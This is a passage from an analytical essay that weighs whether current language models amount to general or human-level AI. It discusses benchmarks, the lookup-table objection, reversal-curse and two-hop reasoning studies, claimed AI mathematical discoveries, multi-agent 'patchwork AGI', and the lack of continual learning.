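Training has since changed in a way that makes the second premise harder to test. Developers now use reinforcement learning on huge numbers of problems in mathematics, software and other fields, so a model's skill at a task may well come from practising it. Such skill would be evidence of narrow ability by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's own standard, and they were already sceptical of professional exams for this reason. GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games is better evidence for the premise than any exam result, provided Astra hadn't trained on very similar games.

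There is also a theoretical reason to expect breadth. Researchers informally call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would take general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with complexity theory, where a method that solves a "complete" problem can be adapted to solve every other problem in its class. Some people now describe language as AGI-complete, because you can turn almost any mental task into a text to be continued, such as a physics problem without its answer or a story that breaks off just before a character reacts. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) goes further and proposes that prediction and intelligence are equivalent.

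This argument only works for a system that can continue every text about as well as people can. A model can predict text very well on average and still fail on the parts that need reasoning. Suppose a solution to a physics problem is 1,000 tokens long and only one token, the answer, is hard. Giving the right answer a probability of 1% instead of 90% raises the loss on that token by about 4.5, but raises the average loss over the whole text by only 0.0045. So the claim that language is AGI-complete explains why training on text could produce general intelligence, but a low average loss doesn't show that it has.

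The models' broad knowledge also leaves out what people never write down. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026) that models decide cases like law students, not like judges. Judges sometimes rule for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions, so training on those opinions doesn't expose a model to the real reasons. A commenter replied that this would make the model ignorant, not unintelligent. That seems right, but ignorance is a problem for any argument that rests on how much the models know.

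### Humanity's Last Exam and the human comparison

The third premise, that no human has the range of a current model, is the easiest to support. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving*, say that people have quietly shifted from comparing AI with individual humans to comparing it with humanity as a whole. In 2025 an expert could still beat the models in nearly any field, but no single expert could beat them in every field.

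They illustrate this with Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 fields. One question asks for a translation of Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. The questions are multiple-choice or have short answers that a program can check, and the exam's designers tried to exclude any that a quick internet search would answer. They also rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer, which partly explains the low early scores.

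Early model scores ranged from 3.3% to 18.8%. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suspect that the median human would score close to zero, though they cite no measurement. A rough calculation supports them. If the questions were spread evenly over 100 fields, a specialist who got all 25 in her own field right and none of the others would score 1%. Even the weakest model would beat her on the whole exam, but she would far outscore the strongest one in her own field if its correct answers were also spread evenly.

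Scores then rose quickly. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% when it could search the web and run code. The score without tools is the better measure of what the model has absorbed, while testing with tools is closer to how a researcher would work. We don't know how close to 100% a perfect expert could get, because some of the official answers are probably wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology.

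The exam is good evidence of broad knowledge, and its questions often need reasoning too. But each question has a known answer that fits in a line or two. The third premise is about the range of tasks a system can do, and answering expert questions in 100 fields is arguably one kind of task.

### Chen and colleagues' case in *Nature*

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published a more careful version of the argument in *Nature* in February 2026. They require both breadth and strong performance within each field. According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, they begin by arguing that general intelligence needn't be perfect or cover every task, since no human meets either condition, and that it needn't work the way a human mind does or exceed human ability.

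They then propose three tiers of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would be unfair because hardly any humans reach it.

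For the lowest tier, they can point to an experiment in which interrogators chatted with a person and a model side by side and had to say which was the person. The interrogators chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen only half the time, so the result suggests that the interrogators were relying on cues that a model can exaggerate. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar complaint in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* about Eugene Goostman, a much older chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges.

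The expert tier is more impressive. Chen and colleagues rightly point out, in a passage that Daily Nous quotes, that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. But Mitchell's point about the bar exam applies here too. A medal at a mathematics olympiad is much stronger evidence of a person's other abilities than of a model's, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence from a model.

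They answer most objections by comparing models to people. When critics object that models state falsehoods, they reply that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models need far more examples than children do, but they argue that slower learning doesn't make the resulting ability worse, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. They compare models that act only on request to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when consulted.

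These answers show that a flaw or a limit needn't rule out intelligence. They are less convincing as a defence of Chen and colleagues' original definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that this definition takes humans as the standard, while the reply about bodies accuses critics of bias for doing the same. Hawking and the oracle are examples of intelligence, but they don't show that models can do almost all the cognitive tasks people can. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the article slips from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. This would be harmless if the two terms meant the same thing, but most definitions of AGI require more than general intelligence.

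### Could a store of answers pass for intelligence?

The main philosophical objection to all of these arguments is that a system could give the right answers without being intelligent. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have written and stored every sensible conversation of that length. Each time you type a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would pass a Turing test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers came from the programmers.

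Nobody could build this machine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, strings of 100 words. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, the machine would have to store 10³⁰⁰ strings, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised this objection against Chen and colleagues at Daily Nous, says that the size of the lookup table doesn't matter, because if an unintelligent machine could in principle do every task, then doing every task can't be what intelligence is. This seems correct, and it is also a problem for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who hold that passing a good enough test should be sufficient and that we should amend the test if it isn't. For any fixed list of questions, however long, there is a table that would pass.

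However, the size of the table matters a great deal for systems that exist. A model with a trillion weights can't contain anything like Block's table, so if it converses sensibly on every subject, it must be using something much more compact. In *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* (Crockett 2025), Agüera y Arcas gives the example of multiplication. You can memorise the products of one-digit numbers, but for larger numbers you need a method. He uses three-digit numbers, but there are only 810,000 pairs of those, and a large model could plausibly store all their products. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a system that reliably multiplied those without a calculator would have to have learned a method.

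Maudlin answers the point about size by saying that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His better argument is based on how we judge other people. We take a person's answers as a sign of intelligence because we assume that something like our own thinking produced them, and we would change our minds if we learned that the person had been reading from a phone. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough unless you know that people have been making convincing fakes. Since developers train models to produce human-like text, fluent conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person or even an alien. This is a reason to want stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that no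 evidence could be enough.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, sets a standard that seems impossible to meet. He argues that statistical token prediction already sufficiently explains what language models do, and that to establish AGI we would need behaviour it can't fully explain. But some physical mechanism presumably explains everything people do too, and if neuroscientists worked it out, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. Knowing that developers trained a model to predict tokens also doesn't explain how its weights predict them. Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

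A well-stocked library is a more realistic comparison than Block's machine. It covers more topics than any person knows about but can't use that knowledge, so the third premise can't establish the conclusion by itself. Unlike a library, a language model can find the relevant material, translate it and apply it to your situation. A sceptic might still call it a library with an excellent librarian who can adapt any passage to a slightly different question. To decide whether that description fits, we need to know how far a model's answers can depart from the nearest one it has stored.

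### How to tell recall from reasoning

The obvious test is to give a model a problem whose solution isn't in its training data. Agüera y Arcas proposed to Crockett a "golden" mathematics test made up entirely of unsolved problems, so that we could be sure the model hadn't seen the answers.

We can't always be sure whether an AI system has worked out an answer or recalled it from its training data. AI systems have produced solutions to some of the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A research paper from January 2026, which a commenter quotes at length on Leiter Reports, says that people announced AI-assisted solutions to four of these problems as new, then found that the literature already contained them. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered another. The researchers thought it highly plausible that humans had already discovered even the solutions that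 nobody had yet found in print. A model that gives a known proof may have worked it out again, but the fact that a problem is listed as "unsolved" doesn't guarantee that its answer is absent from the training data.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, that the Erdős results mostly came from quickly searching and recombining known techniques. This judgement was about proofs from around the start of 2026, so it doesn't cover later ones. Requiring more than recombination is also a strange standard for human-level intelligence, because most human mathematics recombines known techniques too.

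Researchers can also test whether a model is reasoning by changing the problem. New names and numbers shouldn't make much difference, but removing a fact it needs should. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study of medical AI in which models still answered accurately when key information was missing, yet became unstable after small changes to the test. This suggests that the models may have encountered the questions before or relied on unintended clues in them, rather than reasoning.

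Success on new examples isn't always enough either. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from photographs without, and the pigeons could do the same with pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that this doesn't show abstract or flexible reasoning. The pictures were new, but the task was the one the pigeons had been trained on. Evidence that a model can handle a new task, such as a game with unknown rules, is much more useful for the breadth argument, and so are experiments that test whether a model can combine facts it learned separately.

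Many critics say that models can interpolate between examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. One commenter on Leiter Reports explains why this distinction is hard to apply. Suppose a new text has a 90% chance of being within the range of the training data on any one feature. With 100 independent features, the chance that it is within the range on all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. By this measure, almost everything a model does with a new text is extrapolation, including things nobody finds impressive.

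The same commenter suggests looking at how models compute their answers. Researchers at Anthropic found components called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a passage of nonsense contains "florp dax" and later "florp" again, an induction head raises the probability of "dax". No stored answer could explain this, because the words needn't appear together anywhere in the training data. Copying a pattern is much simpler than proving a theorem, but it shows that models contain some general procedures as well as stored facts. More discoveries like this would probably do more to settle the dispute than another high exam score.

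Finding that a model reasons differently from people wouldn't show that it only recalls answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which models often agreed with human evaluators about how reliable a news source was, but used different criteria and stayed confident when they had little evidence. They argue from this that intelligence shouldn't be defined by behaviour. But overconfidence is a flaw in behaviour, and a test that scored confidence would have detected it. They also treat Legg and Hutter's definition as the historical standard, although a large enough lookup table would score very highly on it.

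### General, but at a human level?

The breadth argument is very strong if "general" means only "not narrow". Nobody foresaw most of the tasks that people now give to language models, and no plausible store of answers could cover them all. Anyone who calls these models narrow AI has to name the one narrow task they do. "Predicting text" is too broad to count, since it includes proving theorems and writing software.

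The argument gives much weaker support to the claim that models have reached the human level. Human-level ability requires a model to do nearly all the kinds of task that ordinary people can do. The third premise only supports the idea that a model can do many more kinds of task than any individual, which could be true even if the model couldn't do many of the tasks that ordinary people can.

Todd thinks models fail the other comparison. He grants that they are superhuman at reading and recalling information, but says they are worse than almost all humans at some tasks, such as managing a project lasting more than a couple of days or judging how confident to be in a statement. His examples predate GPT-6 Astra, so some may be out of date, but a single task that most people can do and a model can't is enough to show that the model's range doesn't include all of theirs. Agüera y Arcas accepts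 part of this. He told the Poggio Lab that models are "certainly jagged", and wrote in his 2025 book that they could still fail at planning and logic problems that most people wouldn't find hard. He doesn't think this stops them from being general, since people are uneven too.

Agüera y Arcas and Manyika believe that an AI researcher from 2002 who tried one of today's models would say without hesitation that AGI had arrived. Many probably would, at least after the first conversation. But Goertzel and his colleagues had human-level ability in mind as well as breadth, so one of them might want to work with the model for a few weeks before deciding.

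## Can AI systems combine what they know across fields?

The argument from breadth relies on how many fields a language model covers. But much of the model's appeal is that it might connect them, as a doctor who also knew metallurgy might spot something that doctors and metallurgists both miss. To connect two fields, a model has to hold facts from both, retrieve the relevant ones even when the question doesn't mention them, and combine them into a conclusion that neither field contains. Libraries hold facts and search engines retrieve them, but people normally have to combine them.

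### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes contract, and the skin turns white and numb. Medical papers reported that many patients also had unusually thick blood, with platelets (the cells that start clots) that clumped together easily. Other papers, on diet, reported that fish oil thins the blood and makes platelets less likely to clump. The two sets of papers did not cite each other. Swanson put them together:

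- Raynaud's syndrome goes with thick blood and clumping platelets.
- Fish oil reduces both.
- So fish oil might relieve Raynaud's syndrome.

Swanson ran no experiment, and every fact he used was already in print. Doctors later tested the idea in a double-blind trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), in which 32 patients took either 12 capsules of fish oil a day or an olive-oil placebo. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients who had Raynaud's by itself, but not for those who had it as part of another disease. This small trial gives the idea modest support.

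The inference takes one line, and any medical student could follow it. The hard part was noticing that these papers belonged together, because a million papers form about 500 billion pairs, and nearly all of those pairs yield nothing useful to a doctor.

### Why had models made so few connections?

A language model seems well suited to this kind of work, since it was trained on both sets of papers. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly everything people have written hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that a treatment for one symptom might work for another.

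The economist Tyler Cowen first answered that models probably had made such connections and we just hadn't asked them. By February 2025 he was less sure, and wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) that Patel had received no good answers. Knowing what to ask is a real difficulty, because someone who asks a model whether fish oil could help with Raynaud's syndrome has already made the discovery. But anyone can ask a model to look for unnoticed links in general, so Cowen's first answer became less convincing as more people used the models.

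Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blamed the way companies train models. According to a summary on Slashdot, he thought the field was producing "overly compliant helpers" that fill in the blanks between existing facts and don't question what they have learned. He may be right about scientific revolutions, but this doesn't answer Patel's question, which was why models hadn't even filled in a blank between existing facts, as Swanson did.

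The writer Gwern Branwen suggested that models have nothing like daydreaming. A researcher who reads about blood viscosity on Monday may remember it on Thursday while thinking about cold fingers, whereas a model does nothing between requests. A developer could imitate daydreaming by having a model repeatedly pick pairs of ideas, look for a link between them and discard the dull links. Most pairs would yield nothing useful, so the process would take a lot of computation. It would also need a reliable way to recognise good links, which in medicine may require a clinical trial.

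All these answers assume that a model could combine the facts if something prompted it to. Researchers have tested that assumption directly by teaching models invented facts.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model may be able to retrieve a fact from one starting point but not from another. They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", so that no model could have read about them. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further (fine-tuned it) on 30 paraphrases of each fact. For each person, the name either always came before the description or always came after it.

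After training on facts that put a description before a name, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the facts put the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and 0.0% in the other. The model didn't even assign the right name a higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tried larger models, more data and extra examples of other facts in both orders, but none of these helped.

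The researchers also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. They then took the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had identified and asked it to name the famous child of each parent. It succeeded for 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Because the 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already identified from the child's name, the real gap is larger than the difference between the two percentages.

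The models could infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt. They failed only when they had to retrieve the fact from their weights.

This matters for links like Swanson's. Suppose a model has mostly read sentences of the form "fish oil lowers blood viscosity". Starting from Raynaud's syndrome, it would get to thick blood first and then have to go from blood viscosity back to fish oil, a direction those sentences don't train. Undiscovered links are more likely to depend on obscure facts, which may not appear in both orders in the training text, as widely discussed facts do.

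Research from 2026 has narrowed down the cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated word order from meaning and concluded that models do understand inverse relations, such as parent and child. When the training data included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that a fair test must reverse the relation as well as the names. The reverse of "Ann is Bob's mother" is "Bob is Ann's child", not "Bob is Ann's mother".

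Developers can also reduce the curse by changing how they train models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid words in the training sentences and had models fill them in, so that a model sometimes had to predict the beginning of a sentence from its end. On the invented celebrities, accuracy in the reverse direction was close to 0% after ordinary next-word training, but filling in hidden words raised it to 86.4% with one model and 45.0% with another. Accuracy fell back to 0% if training never hid the name that the reverse question asked for.

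Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for each fact and its reverse. The two patterns were far apart, as if the models had stored them as separate entries. The comparison tested only for simple, linear relationships, so it could have missed a more complicated one. Still, a model that answers correctly in both directions may have learned the fact twice rather than understood it better.

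### Joining two facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can answer questions that require combining two facts. They generated 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a made-up city. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, on the separate facts. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 chains.

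The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They did well on the combined questions when they could write out the intermediate step, a method known as chain of thought, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The order in which a model processes information might have explained the failure. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. To answer at once, it has to look up Russ's spouse in an early layer and her birthplace in a later one. If the facts were stored in random layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50%, but it was at chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama 3 to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed.

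But the models could sometimes join facts. Llama 3 answered some questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated chains of facts. When only one fact was invented, it answered about 20% of questions correctly. For example, after learning that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who had created her favourite language. It could state the real-world fact about 65% of the time, so it would have scored roughly 65% if it had always joined the two facts.

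This pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping for cross-field discoveries. As Balesni and colleagues point out, models more easily combine facts that people have already put side by side, while the facts Swanson connected were in separate literatures.

Two studies from 2026 offer explanations. In one, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on made-up symbols, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been the second step of another question in training. If that fact had appeared only by itself, the model stayed near chance however long it was trained. Its upper layers had learned to output the fact but not to use it as a step in reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues sent the model's output through the same layers again, it could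 answer both kinds of question.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, a November preprint, Shi (2026) taught changed facts to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, for example that a person was now a citizen of Japan. Shi then asked two-step questions that relied on those facts, such as who the head of state of her country was. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 51–54% when the same questions relied on the original facts. In a quarter to a half of their errors after fine-tuning, they gave the intermediate fact, such as "Japan", as the answer.

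The models look up the second fact using their internal representation of the country, mainly in the middle layers. Fine-tuning had barely changed it there, so the model could say "Japan" but still used the old country when it looked up the head of state. Shi added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

Here h is the list of numbers inside the model after it reads "the country of citizenship of" that person, and e is the list after it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. The penalty is zero when the two match. With this change, the models answered 62–71% of the questions without training on two-step questions. If this result holds up, the models could already reason with new facts, but ordinary fine-tuning stored those facts in a form that hindered that reasoning. The result comes from one researcher working on small models, and nobody seems to have tried the method on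 a frontier system.

Having the facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee success either. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting premises. This is a practical problem because web searches return many such distractions. A small model they trained on these puzzles guessed for a long time, then quite suddenly reached 100% accuracy, so training may be able to remove this weakness.

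For questions like these, this probably doesn't matter much for current systems, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Writing "Russ's spouse is Hay" turns a two-step question into two easy ones. But the experiments also help the model a lot, because the questions spell out the steps. It is as if Swanson had been asked which food reduces the thing that is too high in the blood of Raynaud's patients.

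A reasoning model without that hint could still search, for example by listing ten abnormalities found in Raynaud's patients and ten things that affect each one, then checking the hundred candidates. This is far less work than going through 500 billion pairs, and the two-hop results give no reason to think a model couldn't do it. It would still have to tell the promising candidates from the rest, which two-hop questions don't test.

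### Inferring a fact that no document states

Sometimes a conclusion depends on thousands of small clues rather than two facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between real cities and five places with names like "City 50337". One training example might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The training data included about 5,000 examples for each place. None of them identified the place or involved a city less than 2,000 km from it.

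When the researchers then asked the model to identify City 50337, which was Paris, and the other places, it answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also pick out a typical food of the place from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, which required combining its new conclusion with what it already knew.

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models, each on individual flips of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with reasonable confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers identified the right coin for 22 of the 24 models from the probabilities the models gave.

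GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the city and coin tasks when its prompt contained up to 200 of the same examples. This is the opposite of the reversal curse, where putting the fact in the prompt solved the problem. Treutlein and colleagues chose tasks that would show the effect and did little to improve the prompts, so the comparison is rough. They also found learning from scattered clues unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

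*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which models use facts from earlier in their training to explain examples they see later. It suggests that this could explain an earlier finding that models absorb more from sources whose claims are supported by the rest of their training data. The models would be inferring that these sources are reliable, although no document states this.

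So a model trained on a large body of text can reach conclusions that no single document contains. But the researchers made this easier than it would be in practice. Every clue about Paris had the label "City 50337", while the papers on fish oil had no label in common with the papers on Raynaud's syndrome.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

By September 2026 it was much harder to say that models had discovered nothing. The most famous case came from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that one can. In the proof, a vortex tightens and spins faster until its speed grows without limit, while the total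 energy stays finite.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI began with easier, related problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. If they all ran the whole time, they worked about 880,000 hours in total, which would take a person with a full-time job about 440 years.

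People supplied the computing power, but they also chose the problem and started with easier versions of it. OpenAI said it began on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Their result turned out to concern the Euler equations with an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had solved that problem first. But even a rumour that someone has solved a related problem is useful, because it suggests where to look. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that there were also rumours about where OpenAI's proof had come from, and that the company denied all the allegations.

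It is unclear even how to divide credit for the proof within OpenAI. The company says its system produced it, while the summary of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits "mathematicians at OpenAI".

The proof is easier to check than its origins. On the day of the announcement, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted OpenAI's press call with the rival mathematicians' publication of their work in Lean. Lean is a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. OpenAI's announcement links to both a written proof and a Lean version. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the prize problem, but they don't have to trust OpenAI about the steps of the proof.

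Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said "the paper is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it, but this doesn't count against the proof because the institute's rules require a two-year wait after publication.

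The problem belongs to one area of mathematics, where experts already expected a solution soon. The proof may well use ideas from other fields, but this is hard to judge until people can follow it. The proof does clearly show that AI can produce an important result that wasn't in its training data. That goes a good deal further than what Patel asked for, though it isn't quite the same thing.

### Other claimed discoveries

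In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the same model, many of them with Lean proofs. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof may contain errors. One manuscript claims a case of the Hodge conjecture for a class of shapes that both geometers and number theorists study, so some of this work crosses boundaries within mathematics. Checking all 722 manuscripts is a large project, and a Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is interesting or new.

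Some of the Erdős solutions weren't new either, as they turned out to be in the literature already. Critics took this as a sign that the models hadn't discovered anything. That is a little harsh by Swanson's standard. If nobody had connected an offhand remark from 1981 to an open problem, a system that finds the remark and links it to the problem it solves has uncovered what was, in effect, undiscovered public knowledge.

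Benchmarks avoid the question of novelty by using problems with known answers, such as the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra achieved the later score on a corrected set of problems. This is strong evidence that Astra can retrieve and combine mathematical techniques. But the people who wrote the problems already knew that solutions existed, while researchers usually don't know whether the problem they are working on has one.

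The most relevant case outside mathematics is also the least clear. In September Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

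If the group's account is right, the scientists had already chosen the system to study and supplied much of the evidence. Claude might still have contributed the decisive step, but checking this would require comparing what the group told Claude with what Claude concluded. Laboratory tests could confirm that the enzymes work as described, but they wouldn't show who deserves credit for the finding.

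The best evidence of discovery comes from mathematics, partly because a computer can check a proof overnight. A discovery like Swanson's has to be tested on patients over several months. That may explain why medicine has so few confirmed examples, though models may also be worse at making discoveries of this kind.

### Whose ability is it?

We credit Swanson, not the medical databases he searched, with linking fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome. By the same reasoning, a model that chooses its own searches and finds the connection in the results deserves the credit, even if the facts came from the web. But if a scientist chooses the two papers and pastes them into the prompt, the scientist has done the part that Swanson found hard.

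Credit is harder to assign when the work involves many AI systems. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general ability might never belong to a single machine. He described Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of these jobs would be developing new services, so the collection could produce a system to do an unfamiliar task. That would make the collection general even if no system in it was.

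Contrary to this picture, a single language model can provide a great many of the services. But the idea has revived now that companies connect models to one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis that AGI may first appear as a network of agents that are individually below human level. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and another analyse them, while a coordinator assigns the work and assembles the result. Such an AGI could arise without anyone deliberately building it, and tests of a single model would not detect it.

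One objection is that this makes AGI too easy to achieve. A university has experts in every field, but we don't say it has the general intelligence of a very broad person, because its chemists and historians may never speak to each other. Likewise, researchers studying fish oil and Raynaud's had all the facts between them for years without making the connection. A network should be credited with combining knowledge only if something in it works out which parts should exchange information. If a person planned those exchanges in advance, the network can handle the tasks that person foresaw, but perhaps not many others.

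The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents are an intermediate case. They seem to have been more like many copies of one researcher than like a university, which is a reason to credit the underlying model. But the copies needed a way to share results and divide the work, and a single copy might never have found the proof. One test would be to give a single agent the same problem and the same total compute. If that agent failed, the organisation of the agents would deserve part of the credit, much as the harness does for Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

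The Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model, not from Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing five days before it announced the proof. The proof therefore can't count among Astra's achievements in an argument that Astra is AGI. It can count if the claim is that OpenAI's systems taken together are AGI, but anyone making that claim has to explain who or what decides which system gets which problem, a decision that people at OpenAI made in this case.

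## Which missing abilities are said to rule current systems out?

Most people who deny that current systems are AGI accept that models can prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games, but say they still lack something ordinary people have. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Gary Marcus sees important advances in GPT-6 Astra, for example in programming, but no evidence that it has the general abilities AGI requires. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

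### Learning that lasts

The most serious of these alleged gaps is the lack of continual learning. Training adjusts a model's weights by checking its predictions against real text. When someone uses the finished model, there is no correct answer to check against, and the weights do not change. A rule that the model picks up from a user's message therefore lasts only for that conversation.

Developers could keep adjusting the weights, but they have good reasons not to. Millions of people share one set of weights, so something a model learned from one customer's contracts might appear in its answers to another. Training on new material also tends to damage old skills, because the same weights store both, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. And developers can't rely on tests done before release if the model changes afterward. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations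 on Twitter, was posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016.

Engineers instead use substitutes for lasting memory. They can put everything relevant into the model's input, which in some products can hold a million tokens. They can have the model write notes to a file and read them at the start of the next session. They can also use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database of documents for passages relevant to the user's request and adds them to the input.

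Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover for a weakness and so create an illusion of general ability. Long inputs take a lot of computation, since the standard method compares each token with every earlier one, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons. If an office job produced 50,000 tokens of messages, documents and conversation a day, it would also fill a million-token input in 20 working days. Hendrycks and colleagues say retrieval hides two separate problems. A model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no growing store of its own experiences.

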